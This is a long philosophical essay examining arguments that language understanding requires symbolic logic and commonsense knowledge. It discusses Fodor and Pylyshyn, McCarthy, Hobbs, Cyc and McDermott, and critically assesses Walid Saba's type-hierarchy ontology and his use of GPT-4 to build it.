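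Some critics reject the premise that people are systematic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opponents of compositionality insist that productivity and systematicity are limited and suggest other explanations for them. Idioms are one limit, because knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't tell anyone that "The man kicked the bucket" can mean that he died. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted this and admitted that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are, but they thought many apparent exceptions have a regular explanation. For example, a good book is good to read and a good rest leaves one refreshed, but "good" may mean "answering to the relevant interest" in both cases.

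A more serious difficulty is the substantial evidence, cited by Hadley, that children are not strongly systematic in the earliest stages of language learning. Hadley also notes that systematicity depends on the propositional attitude involved. Someone who believes that Kim sees a tree is unlikely to believe that a tree sees Kim, although they can understand both sentences and imagine a cartoon of the second.

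These limits are evidence against a strict law of nature, but adults' understanding of "The girl loves John" still needs explaining. If people have gaps in what they understand, a few gaps in a network's abilities don't show that it understands nothing.

### Whether training can supply the structure

Fodor and Pylyshyn knew that networks learn, but they regarded this as a kind of statistical modelling. A network comes to infer A from "A & B" because the two occurred together in its training, and this need not help it infer C from "C & D". They demanded a mechanism that would produce only systematic minds, and said that symbolic architecture was the only known mechanism that would.

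But a kind of network that can have gaps won't necessarily have them after training. Chalmers points out that a human brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either. For him, the question is whether normal development reliably produces a systematic brain. One can likewise ask whether training reliably produces a systematic network.

If training does produce constituents, even in the strict classical sense, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the network has implemented a symbolic system, and their theory of the mind would survive. But this would be no objection to the network, because it would have the structure they required even though nobody had programmed it in. Using their argument against today's language models therefore requires the further premise that a network cannot acquire such structure by training.

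The 1988 argument does not prove this. Smolensky himself doubted in 1990 that networks could learn to represent linguistic structure, but only "in the short term, at least". Researchers still disagree about whether they have done so. Woydt maintains in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025, revised January 2026) that no neural network has yet learned human-like systematic compositionality. Russin and colleagues think recent findings suggest that modern networks without built-in symbols can reproduce the behaviour that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought required them.

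## The argument that understanding requires logic and commonsense knowledge

A hearer can know what every word in a sentence means and how the words combine, yet not know what the speaker meant. If a waiter tells a colleague that the corner table wants another beer, the colleague has to work out that the people at the table want it. The waiter doesn't mention them because everybody knows that tables don't drink. The example comes from *EAI Researcher*, a profile of Walid Saba (Lynch, 2023).

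Speakers leave out what hearers can infer, so anyone interpreting them has to supply it. Saba concluded in *Language, logic and ontology* (2007) that understanding language is mostly commonsense reasoning, and that researchers must formalize both the reasoning and the knowledge it uses. He called this view "understanding as reasoning". It doesn't depend on Fodor and Pylyshyn's claims about systematicity, because a machine could combine the parts of every sentence correctly and still fail to infer what the speaker left out. But even if understanding requires knowledge, a further argument is needed to show that the knowledge must take the form of logic.

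### Choosing between readings

Saba compares two sentences that differ only in their verb:

- John defended a jailed activist in every country.
- John knows a jailed activist in every country.

Most readers can easily take the first sentence to be about a single activist, whom John defended in one country after another:

∃x (JailedActivist(x) ∧ ∀y (Country(y) → DefendedIn(John, x, y)))

They take the second to be about many activists, at least one for each country:

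∀y (Country(y) → ∃x (Activist(x) ∧ JailedIn(x, y) ∧ Knows(John, x)))

The first sentence can also have this second kind of reading, with "Defended" in place of "Knows". But if the second sentence were about a single activist, it would mean

∃x (Activist(x) ∧ Knows(John, x) ∧ ∀y (Country(y) → JailedIn(x, y)))

and someone would have to be in jail in every country. Readers reject this because they know that nobody can be in jail in two countries at once:

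∀x ∀y ∀z (JailedIn(x, y) ∧ JailedIn(x, z) → y = z)

If the activist were in jail in both France and Spain, France and Spain would be the same country. A program with this rule and a list of countries could find the contradiction and choose the other reading.

Saba thinks such choices depend on how the world is rather than on grammar or meaning, but the formulas suggest that he is only partly right. In the first sentence, "in every country" tells us where John did the defending, and in the second, it tells us where the activists are in jail. Defending someone happens in a place but knowing someone doesn't, and that difference seems to be part of what the two verbs mean. Saba also cites experiments suggesting that people prefer different scopes even in the same context, so common knowledge doesn't always lead hearers to the same reading.

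### Conclusions that new information can overturn

Saba's other example is about a pronoun. "John shot a policeman. He immediately fled" suggests that John fled. If the second sentence is "He immediately fell down", "he" is more likely to be the policeman. Readers know that people who shoot someone tend to run away and people who are shot tend to fall.

One can write the rule for falling as follows, where "Ab" is short for "abnormal":

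Shot(x, y) ∧ FellDown(he) ∧ ¬Ab(x, y) → he = y

An interpreter that assumes a case is normal unless it has evidence otherwise will conclude that "he" is the policeman. Suppose it then learns that John is seven years old and was firing a bazooka. If it has a rule that a small child firing a bazooka makes the case abnormal, the conclusion no longer follows, and John becomes the better candidate. The rule for fleeing has exceptions too, since a slightly injured policeman might run away to avoid being shot again.

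Reasoning is defeasible if new information can make someone withdraw a conclusion without giving up any of the original information. Ordinary deduction is not defeasible, because if some premises imply A, they still imply A when any premise B is added. Logicians call this property monotonicity, so they call a logic for defeasible reasoning "non-monotonic". Everyday knowledge is full of rules with exceptions, so a logic of common sense must go beyond the logic Frege invented.

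### McCarthy's advice taker

The American computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the first major project of this kind at a conference in December 1958. His paper *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) described an "advice taker", a program that people could improve just by telling it things. McCarthy said a program has common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows.

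In his example, somebody at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program has facts such as at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home) and walkable(home). It also has a rule about walking, which in modern notation is

at(I, a) ∧ at(a, p) ∧ at(b, p) ∧ walkable(p) → can(go(a, b, walking)).

Substituting "desk" for a, "car" for b and "home" for p gives can(go(desk, car, walking)). By a similar rule, the person can drive from home to the airport, because both are in a county where one can drive. The program joins the two steps into a plan and derives do(go(desk, car, walking)), an instruction to walk to the car.

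McCarthy used general rules because nobody remembers a separate fact about every possible trip. A county with n places has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of places, so a hundred places would require 4,950 such facts.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because it might be cheaper to take a taxi, or the traveller might decide to cancel the flight. He also asked how a machine that stores millions of facts could pick out the few that matter to a problem.

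McCarthy answered that the logic would be faultless even though nobody could guarantee the premises. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he expected this complexity to be easy to add once the conceptual difficulties had been solved in small examples. Bar-Hillel's taxi is an early example of the problem defeasible reasoning has to solve. Bar-Hillel's question about relevance is harder to answer, because a program can't check every fact it has for a possible exception.

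### Naive physics and Hobbs's theory of the world

In "The Naive Physics Manifesto" (1979), the British computer scientist Patrick Hayes called on researchers to write down in logic what ordinary people know about objects, liquids, space and movement, before they worried about programs that would use this knowledge. He described events using "histories", which are bounded pieces of space and time, such as the region that a stream of water fills while somebody pours it.

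In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy objected that these "space time tubes" complicate most everyday reasoning for no benefit. He wrote that common sense has to work without clear boundaries, exact quantities or a precise theory. Someone who drops a barometer from a roof and times its fall can calculate the building's height with the formula s = ½gt², which gives about 44 metres for a three-second fall. But the formula doesn't specify whether it is the right one to use or when to start the watch.

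The American computer scientist Jerry Hobbs connected this work to language. In *World Knowledge and Word Meaning*, he argued that people use words to talk about the world, so an account of what words mean has to begin with how people view the world. Hobbs (1985), in *Ontological Promiscuity*, designed a notation for this purpose. He represented "A boy wanted to build a boat quickly" like this:

Past(e₁) ∧ want′(e₁, x, e₂) ∧ quick′(e₂, e₃) ∧ build′(e₃, x, y) ∧ boy(x) ∧ boat(y)

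Here e₃ is the boy's building of the boat, e₂ is the quickness of that building, and e₁ is his wanting it to be quick. Each has its own symbol because later sentences may refer to it. In *Discourse and Inference*, Hobbs (2003) gives "It should be seaworthy" and "But it always takes a long time" as possible next sentences. The word "it" refers to the boat, y, in the first and to the building, e₃, in the second.

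The boat may never exist, so Hobbs let his formulas range over everything people can talk about and used a separate predicate to mark the things that really exist. "John worships Zeus" can then be true even though Zeus does not exist.

Hobbs argued that explaining meaning is impossible using the theory of the world that physics and the other sciences supply, because it would require all of science. With a theory that matches the way people talk, however, "semantics becomes very nearly trivial". Saba often relies on this remark, but Hobbs was referring only to translating sentences into formulas. He added that connected discourse would still pose plenty of puzzles, such as working out what "it" refers to.

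Reports of belief were a problem for Hobbs's simple notation. If John believes that the Evening Star is rising, the notation lets one replace "the Evening Star" with "the Morning Star", although John may not know that they are the same planet. Hobbs proposed to keep the simple formula and have the interpreter read it differently only when it caused a problem. The phrase would then refer to an abstract object related to the planet. This resembles Frege's view that the phrase refers to its sense, but Frege held this as a general rule for belief reports.

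### Cyc

In 1984, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began to write down common sense on a large scale. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that his team had spent a person-century building a system with about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written rules, or "axioms". One was that you have to be awake to eat. Another was that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

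Lenat wanted this knowledge partly to interpret pronouns. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators. He thought that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions, but that anyone who knew a few things about police and demonstrators could answer them easily.

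The team learned to write general rules wherever they could. For example, Cyc had a rule that two professions are probably unrelated unless one is a kind of the other. With that rule and a thousand entries such as "Surgeons are doctors", the team didn't have to write another million such as "Surgeons are rarely masons".

Cyc's developers also made most rules defeasible, meaning they allowed exceptions. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. At first, the developers gave each rule a number for how certain it was. This became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, because each number affected how a rule compared with all the others. The team then treated rules as true by default within a particular context, such as a wedding or a camping trip, and had Cyc weigh the arguments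 for and against a conclusion.

Lenat thought that once people had written a million axioms by hand, Cyc could start learning the rest by reading, beginning in the mid-1990s. Yuxi Liu's essay *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) reports that the system grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build, but never achieved the breakthrough Lenat expected.

Cyc did find some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. It learned from an organizational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and inferred that they knew each other.

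Liu considers Cyc a failure. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it "a magnificent experiment" but says it showed the need for more than logic. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, is more sympathetic and credits Lenat as the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Cyc's history is strong evidence against writing common sense by hand as a way to get a machine to learn from text. But machines might acquire common sense in another way, so this history isn't evidence that they can understand language without it.

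### Whether a machine can learn what nobody says

In *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, a 2021 essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Saba argues that learning from data can't recover the shared knowledge that people leave out of text. He calls this omission the "missing text phenomenon" and gives three reasons for his view. One is that neural networks can't represent intensions, which he supports with examples like the one about Madrid and the capital of Spain. The other two concern compression and statistics.

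The argument from compression starts from the mathematical result that a system can learn from data only if it can compress the data into a short description of their patterns. Speakers compress their thoughts by leaving things out, so listeners must uncompress what they hear to understand it. Saba concludes that machine learning and language understanding are contradictory.

A system can compress a large body of data when it learns in order to expand a single utterance when it understands. In learning theory, a compression scheme includes a procedure for reconstructing what it left out. With a suitable code, a word to which a language model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store. Suppose a model has read "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because the trophy was too" and gives the next word, "big", a probability of 1/16. Storing that word then takes about four bits.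 If the model has learned that things must be smaller than their containers, it may raise the probability to 1/2, which reduces the storage to about one bit. Better compression can therefore come from the same knowledge that hearers use to fill in what speakers leave out.

Saba's statistical argument uses nearly the same sentence. "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small" is about the suitcase, but with "big" it is about the trophy. He says that "small" and "big" occur in the same contexts with equal probability, so statistics can't distinguish the two sentences. Even if the two words are equally common, this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 100 similar passages the writers name the object instead of saying "it":

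| | "too big" | "too small" |
|---|---|---|
| The trophy was | 45 | 5 |
| The suitcase was | 5 | 45 |

Each adjective occurs 50 times, so frequency alone doesn't help. But "too big" goes with the trophy in 45 of 50 cases, and a system that learned this could use it to interpret the pronoun. In 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google used a method of this kind. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used a language model to compute which sentence was more probable. Saba (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, replied that their paper had three serious flaws and that no data-driven method could be a serious model of commonsense reasoning.

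Saba anticipates the objection that a system could learn such patterns from enough examples. He estimates that it would need about 40 million variations of the trophy sentence, because it would have to learn about bags, suitcases and briefcases separately. That would be true of a system that memorized sentences, but a system that treats words alike when they occur in similar contexts can apply what it learns about suitcases to briefcases, even if nobody has given it a category of containers.

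His most important claim is that the missing knowledge is "not even 'there' in the data". Lenat had similarly said that Cyc's axioms were unlikely to appear even in children's encyclopedias. But a writer may have a reason to state what others leave out. A traveller who complains that a suitcase was too small for her boots has stated part of what the trophy sentence omits. Lenat himself put one such piece of knowledge in print, the rule that people have to be awake to eat.

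Text can also contain evidence of facts that nobody states. People in stories usually wake up before they have breakfast, so a learner could pick up this pattern without reading a rule that states it.

This reply has limits, because people write more about what is unusual. Newspapers report far more plane crashes than safe landings, so a learner that treated frequency in text as frequency in the world would make mistakes. Text may also contain too little evidence of some facts for any learner to find them. How much a language model can recover from text is therefore an empirical question that Saba's argument doesn't settle.

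In Lynch's profile, Saba gives a more general reason for doubting that machines can learn what matters. He says that people with different experiences would learn different things, but nobody is allowed to learn a different formula for the circumference of a circle. This shows that the formula doesn't depend on anyone's experience, but people can still learn it, as schoolchildren do.

Even if text lacked the necessary knowledge, it wouldn't follow that a machine needs logic. The machine might get the knowledge from cameras, from acting in the world or from people who correct its mistakes, and store it in numerical weights.

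### McDermott's critique

In 1987, Drew McDermott of Yale University published the most damaging criticism of the logical programme, "A Critique of Pure Reason", named after Kant's book. Reichgelt (1987) lists the "logicists" it attacked, among them McCarthy, Hayes, Hobbs and McDermott himself.

Logicists hoped to write down what people know before deciding how a program would use it. Logic seemed to make this possible, because what follows from a set of facts doesn't depend on which program draws the conclusions. But this helps only if much of thinking is deduction, and McDermott had come to believe that it isn't.

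One of McDermott's examples was inferring why a soda cup is empty. Somebody probably drank the soda, but it could have been spilled, so the conclusion is an explanation, not a deduction. Interpreting a pronoun is often similar. The policeman's wound would explain why "he" fell down, but it doesn't prove that "he" is the policeman. McDermott also pointed out that people make plans without proving that they will work.

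Non-monotonic logic was supposed to help, because it allows conclusions that the premises don't guarantee. McDermott and Steve Hanks had found a simple case in which it failed. Fred is alive and a gun is loaded. Somebody waits a moment and then fires the gun at Fred. The program has a rule that things normally stay as they are, and it assumes as few exceptions as possible. It should conclude that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies, in which case Fred's death is the only exception. But if the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives, there is also only one exception, so the logic doesn't determine which outcome to conclude.

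McCarthy answered in his notes that his group had already produced two formalisms that solve the problem by giving priority to earlier events. Nothing during the wait implies that the gun became unloaded, so the program should first conclude that it is still loaded and then infer that the shot kills Fred. The simplest way to do this is to assume that exceptions happen as late as possible, but that causes problems in other cases. If someone parks a car at nine and finds it gone at five, the program will infer that the thief came just before five. McCarthy expected McDermott to find more problems and his own group to keep solving them.

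He conceded that explaining the empty cup takes more than deduction, but insisted that deduction is an essential part of it. He also accepted that nobody had yet managed to write down people's knowledge separately from how they use it, because no formalism was general enough.

Other researchers thought McDermott had been too gentle. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared him to a child who has good reasons to think there is no Santa Claus but doesn't want to believe them. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed that most reasoning isn't deductive, because any set of beliefs has countless consequences, most of them useless, and a reasoner has to choose which to draw. The choice depends on what the reasoner wants as well as what it believes. For Doyle, a default rule expresses a preference for a certain assumption. He still thought that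 researchers should specify a program's knowledge before writing the program, as long as they included its preferences and plans as well as its facts.

Hobbs later defended a much weaker claim. To say that logic is the language of thought, he wrote, is only to say that one can describe many mental processes, at a high level, as having six features. A thinker can

- hold two ideas together,
- move from one idea to another that it implies,
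- notice obvious contradictions, such as a cat that is a dog,
- distinguish a dog biting a man from a man biting a dog,
- apply a general principle to a particular case, and
- withdraw a conclusion when there is reason to.

The first five items on Hobbs's list amount to ordinary first-order logic, and the sixth makes that logic defeasible. Psychologists have found that people reason badly in some logical tasks, but Hobbs replied that most of these tasks involve double negation or the step from "if P, then Q" to "if not Q, then not P", neither of which is on his list.

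Hobbs's claim is easier to defend than McCarthy's, but it does little to show that machines need symbols. Hobbs stated the features in terms of "concepts" and added that one could just as well speak of "neural elements", so a neural network with all six features would satisfy his description. McCarthy had challenged his critics to find a way of doing things that was much better and "isn't just logic in disguise". If Hobbs is right, a network that did things much better might still be logic in disguise, and logicists could say that it used logic even though nobody had written down any axioms.

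## Saba's route from the context principle to a symbolic ontology

Cyc's developers wrote down common sense by hand and chose its categories themselves. Walid Saba thinks the right categories are already implicit in the way people talk, so researchers should discover them instead of inventing them. His papers from 2007 to 2024 contain an argument that begins with Frege and ends with a design for a machine. It runs roughly as follows:

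1. Nobody should ask for the meaning of a word in isolation.
2. A word gets its meaning from all the contexts in which it can appear.
3. So researchers can discover what words mean by analysing how people use them.
4. Language models show that this works on a large scale. They succeeded because they learn from use, not because they are neural networks.
5. What people can sensibly say about a thing shows what type of thing it is.
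6. These types form a hierarchy, which is the ontology implicit in ordinary language.
7. A symbolic system built on this ontology could learn from use as language models do, but people could also inspect what it knows and rely on its inferences.

The claim about all contexts goes beyond Frege's rule, but the rest of the argument needs only his advice to study words in sentences.

In 2007, Saba said his method was rooted in Frege's compositionality. He thought compositionality rests on an idea he found in Michael Dummett's book on Frege, that understanding a word consists in grasping how it can be used in sentences. He did not mention the context principle then. It appears in his papers from 2023 on, but his procedure in them is nearly the same as in 2007.

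### What Saba thinks language models got right

Saba distinguishes top-down research, which starts from general principles, from bottom-up research, which starts from data. He thinks top-down work on language failed because nobody knows any principles to start from, and he told Lynch that anyone who tries it is "playing God". His examples of such failures include Lenat's work and Montague's logical treatment of English. In 2007, however, he still hoped to build on Montague's thesis that there is no theoretical difference between ordinary and artificial languages.

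Language models started from text and got much further. Saba credits their success to this bottom-up strategy, which a symbolic system could also use, and so considers it "not a reflection on the symbolic vs. subsymbolic debate".

Cyc was symbolic and top-down, whereas language models are neural and bottom-up, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. To find out, someone would have to build a symbolic system that learns from language use on a similar scale, as Saba proposes.

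Saba's opinion of language models has changed. According to the notes for *#68 DR. WALID SABA 2.0*, an interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, he once thought that large statistical models were bound to fail because they were like an attempt to memorise infinity in a huge lookup table. The notes for a later episode list a segment on his "change of heart". In *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs*, Saba (2023) called GPT-4's abilities a theoretical milestone. He wrote that bottom-up learning can uncover "quite a bit of semantics" and even quite a bit of commonsense knowledge from ordinary text. This is hard to reconcile with his 2021 claim that the knowledge people leave unsaid is not in the data at all.

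Saba became more critical again in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a Communications of the ACM piece he wrote in late 2024, when o1 was OpenAI's latest model. He again used the image of a lookup table and predicted that language models would "never" manage high-level reasoning. He still wanted to keep machine learning as one module among many, alongside others for tasks such as deduction and planning. He appears to have published nothing on the subject in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether newer models have changed his mind.

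### Sorting things by what people can sensibly say

In *Symbolic and Language Agnostic Large Language Models*, Saba (2023) finds Frege and Hobbs rather vague about how to get from use to meaning. He takes his method from the American philosopher Fred Sommers, who published a theory of types in 1963. Ontology.co's *Complete Bibliography of Fred Sommers* lists a 1959 forerunner of that theory, "The Ordinary Language Tree".

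Sommers asked what one can sensibly say of a thing, whether or not it is true. "The apple is delicious" makes sense even if the apple is rotten, but "Thursday is delicious" is neither true nor false because it makes no sense. Since cakes can also be delicious, apples and cakes must share a type, perhaps food. Saba compares this with type checking in some programming languages, where x in the expression x + 3 has to be a number because 3 can't be added to a list of names.

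Frege did not draw this distinction in the *Basic Laws*. He required a predicate to yield a truth value for every object, so "Thursday is delicious" would be false. He also worried about how to show that Julius Caesar is not a number, whereas a follower of Sommers could dismiss "Caesar is a number" as nonsense. Saba may follow Frege in looking at how words occur in sentences, but he follows Sommers in looking for which predicates can sensibly apply to which things.

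Saba's procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of concepts, which nouns express, and a set of properties, which adjectives and verbs express.
2. For each property p and concept c, decide whether people can sensibly say p of c. If they can, app(p, c) is true, and otherwise it is false.
3. For each property p, collect the concepts that passed the test: C_p = {c | app(p, c)}.
4. Compare these sets. If one is a subset of another, its type goes below the other's type in the hierarchy.

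Here are plausible answers for five nouns and five adjectives:

| | interesting | heavy | hungry | articulate | imminent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| dog | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| hammer | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| stone | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| election | yes | no | no | no | yes |

Each column gives a set. The set for "articulate" is {teacher}, which is a subset of the set for "hungry", {teacher, dog}. That is a subset of the set for "heavy", {teacher, dog, hammer, stone}, and all five nouns are in the set for "interesting". The set for "imminent", {election}, has nothing in common with the set for "heavy", so it starts a separate branch:

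- **interesting** (entity)
  - **heavy** (physical thing): hammer, stone
    - **hungry** (living thing): dog
      - **articulate** (human): teacher
  - **imminent** (event): election

The names in brackets don't come from the table. Saba allows any label that fits the members of a set. Hammers and stones share a place because no adjective in the table separates them, but adding "manufactured" would give hammers their own branch.

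A program can derive general rules from such a tree, for instance that whatever can be articulate can also be hungry:

∀c (app(articulate, c) → app(hungry, c))

This doesn't mean that articulate people are hungry, only that it makes sense to ask whether they are.

Adding "plumber" to the table would show a limit of the method. Whatever people can sensibly say of a teacher, they can also say of a plumber, so both words end up in the same place although they differ in meaning. Saba accepts this. Saba (2020), in *Language and its Commonsense*, argues that formal semantics may have gone wrong by failing to separate types, such as human, from properties that things of a type may have. In 2007, he counted being a professor as a property of humans, and wrote its definition as

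∀x :: human (Professor(x) ↔ F₂(x)),

where "x :: human" means that x is of type human. But F₂ stands for a logical expression that he did not supply. So the hierarchy shows what type of thing a professor is, but most of the meaning of "professor" has to come from somewhere else.

### What a program could do with the types

Types can help choose between a word's meanings. In "John married a star", the verb requires two humans, so "star" must mean a famous person. In "John discovered a star", the word could also mean a celestial body, so the sentence stays ambiguous.

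Saba also uses types to recover what speakers leave out. Suppose a waiter says, "The loud omelet wants a beer." The verb "want" requires a person as its subject, but an omelet is food, and neither type is a subtype of the other. The program therefore looks for the most salient relation between people and omelets, finds that people eat food, and reads the sentence as "The loud person eating the omelet wants a beer."

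The types show that something is missing, but they don't determine what it is. People also cook omelets, so the loud person could be the cook. To choose the customer, the program needs information about which relation is most salient in a restaurant, and Saba's example presupposes that information.

### From "articulate human" to the property of articulation

Saba next turns adjectives and verbs into nouns. That people can sensibly say "articulate human" becomes the claim that a human can have the property of articulation:

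app(articulate, human) → hasProp(articulation, human)

In the same way, "hungry" becomes a state, hunger, that living things can be in. The verb "manufacture" becomes an activity in which a human can be the agent and a tool the object. Saba calls hasProp and similar relations "primitive", and says that researchers can find them by looking at the different ways of using the word "is":

| Sentence | Primitive relation |
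|---|---|
| Mary is wise | Mary hasProp wisdom |
| Carlos is ill | Carlos inState illness |
| Olga is dancing | Olga agentOf dancing |
| Sara is greeted | Sara objectOf greeting |
| Dan is 69 years old | Dan's age hasValue 69 years |

These relations are Saba's "dimensions of meaning". The entry for "book", for example, lists properties that books can have, such as popularity, and activities they can be the object of, such as reading. A reading can itself be boring or interesting, so reading has its own entry, and the entries form a web.

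Saba points out that this step adds a good deal of information, but the information can't come from the procedure so far, so someone has to know it already. "Wise" and "ill" both get a "yes" for humans, and a table of such answers doesn't show that wisdom is a property and illness is a state. Grammar doesn't always show the difference either. Saba analyses "Sara is running" with the relation agentOf but "Sheba is running" with participantIn.

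He also describes the primitive relations as "language-agnostic". In the Institute for Experiential AI's *What Are Large Language Models?* (2024), he said he hoped to build "THE ontology" that underlies all natural languages. His examples are all in English, however. According to Liefke, in *Natural Language Ontology and Semantic Theory*, languages share many ontological commitments, including to individuals, properties and events, but differ in others. Her example of a difference is degrees, which may matter for sentences about how old or tall someone is. A shared core is therefore plausible, but a single complete ontology is less so.

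### Measuring similarity

Once words have entries, a program can compare them. Saba gives each item in an entry a weight between 0 and 1 for how commonly people say it. In his example, "book" has popularity with a weight of 0.75 and controversy with 0.73, and "publication" has the same properties with weights of 0.72 and 0.71. The similarity for each shared property is 1 minus the difference between the weights:

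popularity: 1 − (0.75 − 0.72) = 0.97

controversy: 1 − (0.73 − 0.71) = 0.98

The average, 0.975, is the similarity along the hasProp dimension. Saba then averages the results for all the dimensions.

The formula as Saba wrote it in 2023 is flawed because it ignores properties that only one of the words has. Suppose "teacher" has popularity with a weight of 0.75 and articulation with a weight of 0.90. If popularity is the only property it shares with "book", and has the same weight for both, the formula would give the pair a perfect score of 1 and rate "teacher" as more similar to "book" than "publication" is.

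In *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'*, Saba proposes two other measures that avoid this. One is the weighted Jaccard similarity, which compares two words' weights for each property and divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones, counting a missing property as 0. "Book" and "publication" score 1.43/1.48, or about 0.97, while "book" and "teacher" score 0.75/2.38, or about 0.32.

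The other measure is cosine similarity, which researchers also use to compare the vectors of distributional semantics. Saba's entries are in effect vectors too, since each is a list of numbers, but unlike in distributional vectors, every number has a label that people can read, such as "popularity". The labels help anyone who wants to check what the system has learned. Even so, his proposal is closer to distributional semantics than the contrast between symbols and statistics suggests.

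### What Saba has built so far

For the 2007 paper, Saba analysed by hand how about 1,000 adjectives and verbs apply to about 1,000 nouns. Judging all of the roughly one million possible pairs separately, at five seconds each, would take one person about 35 working weeks. He published fragments of the resulting hierarchy, but not the full set of judgments or any check on whether other people would agree with them.

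Saba planned to automate the work by searching a large body of text. But a search can show only that people use a combination, not that an unused combination is nonsense. For example, hardly anyone has written about a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft, but the phrase makes sense.

In 2023, Saba used GPT-4 instead. He gave it sentences with a gap, such as "Das Kapital was a very ___ book", and asked for 25 plausible words to fill each gap. The words for this sentence included "influential", "controversial", "profound" and "polemical". Those for "Jon has ___ the book" included "wrote", "criticized" and "translated".

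The hierarchy depends on the "no" answers as much as on the "yes" answers, but these lists don't provide "no" answers. A word may be missing from a list of 25 just because others came to mind first. For example, "heavy" is not on the list for *Das Kapital*, and if a missing word counted as a "no", the hierarchy would not classify books as physical things. Asking about each pair directly would be a better test.

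Saba promises in his 2024 paper to show that his symbolic vectors do better than existing ones on a well-known test of word similarity, but he later says that he is still experimenting with such tests and gives no scores. He does show that one can use the entries to produce sentences such as "I enjoyed the interesting reading of the new book." These demonstrations make the idea clear, but they are far from a symbolic system that learns from use on the scale of a language model.

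### Whether making sense is a yes-or-no matter

Saba says that an elephant can be more or less smart, but that it either makes sense to call an elephant smart or it doesn't. He thinks a five-year-old could easily tell whether such a description makes sense. He also argues that reasoning needs definite answers. For example, if John likes every famous actress and Liz is a famous actress, then John likes Liz, however famous she is.

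This argument shows that a program has to settle on an answer before it can reason with it, but not that people agree on the answers. One of Saba's rules is that people can call any living thing hungry. Some people would reject "a hungry oak", while a gardener might describe roses as hungry. If people can't call plants hungry, the word defines a category of animals instead of living things, and the hierarchy changes.

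The answers can also change with the world. In 2007, Saba thought "fake song" should sound meaningless, but now that software can imitate singers, people have a use for the phrase.

Saba sometimes overrules ordinary usage. He insists that a talk can't be informed, only the person who gives it, although "an informed talk" is normal English. He may be right about talks, but then he is using a theory of what talks are to decide what makes sense, when his procedure was supposed to infer what talks are from what it makes sense to say about them.

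### Ambiguous words and the shape of the tree

A legged animal, a machine and a show can all run. If "run" had only one meaning, the procedure would group them in a strange type of running things. To prevent this, Saba requires the user to start with a list of "distinct senses" of each word. But anyone who can list the senses of "run" already knows a good deal about what it means, which the procedure was meant to reveal.

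Saba answers that the finished hierarchy explains how the senses are related. If the same verb appears in matching places on two branches, he treats one use as a metaphor derived from the other. For example, both water and information can flow, be polluted or drown someone. He takes this as a sign that the branch for abstract things mirrors the branch for physical ones. This is an interesting way to study metaphors, but it works only after someone has separated the senses.

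Sommers had a way to detect ambiguity from the judgments themselves. In a tree, any two sets must either be nested or have no members in common. Saba says that the hierarchy is a strict tree because app(p, c) is always either true or false, but that doesn't follow. He notes that people manufacture cars and couches, and that a car can be idle but a couch can't. If we add "worker", the sets overlap and neither contains the other:

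| | manufactured | idle |
|---|---|---|
| couch | yes | no |
| car | yes | yes |
| worker | no | yes |

Under Sommers's rule, one of the predicates in such a case must be ambiguous. Perhaps "idle" means one thing when said of machines and another when said of people, and separating these senses restores the tree.

The rule detects ambiguity without a prior list of senses, but it also makes counterexamples to the tree impossible, because whenever the sets overlap, one can split a word until they don't. Zadrozny made every language compositional in much the same way, by replacing its meanings. To show that ordinary language forms a tree, Saba would need independent evidence that the words he splits are ambiguous.

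"Book" is a harder case. A book can be heavy, like a stone, and well argued, like a theory, but neither a stone nor a theory can be both. Saba would distinguish the physical book from its content. Yet people use both senses at once, as in his own example of a massive red book written by Tolstoy. A system that separates the senses must then link them again to understand the sentence.

Saba rules out types with more than one parent and counts their absence as one of his main results. Allowing them would make the hierarchy a network, in which books could be both physical things and works. Such a network could fit overlapping judgments without splitting words.

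### Using a language model as the judge

Saba calls it ironic to use GPT-4 to build an alternative to language models. He justifies the choice by saying that such models are good at predicting a missing word. By 2024, he thought they could automate the analysis completely.

This is consistent with his complaint that nobody can read a network's knowledge from its weights, because a researcher could question the network and write down its answers as labelled symbols that people could inspect. GPT-4 wouldn't need to understand anything for this to work, just as a dictionary is a useful source of information about words without understanding them.

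Using GPT-4's judgments to build the ontology weakens Saba's claim about what statistical learning can capture. In 2007, he regarded judgments such as whether elephants can be smart as part of the common sense children need to understand language. If GPT-4 can supply these judgments reliably, a neural network has learned that part of common sense from data. Otherwise, its mistakes will end up in the ontology. Saba reports that GPT-4 takes "informed" to describe the talk instead of the speaker, so by his own standard it would give a wrong answer for app(informed, talk).

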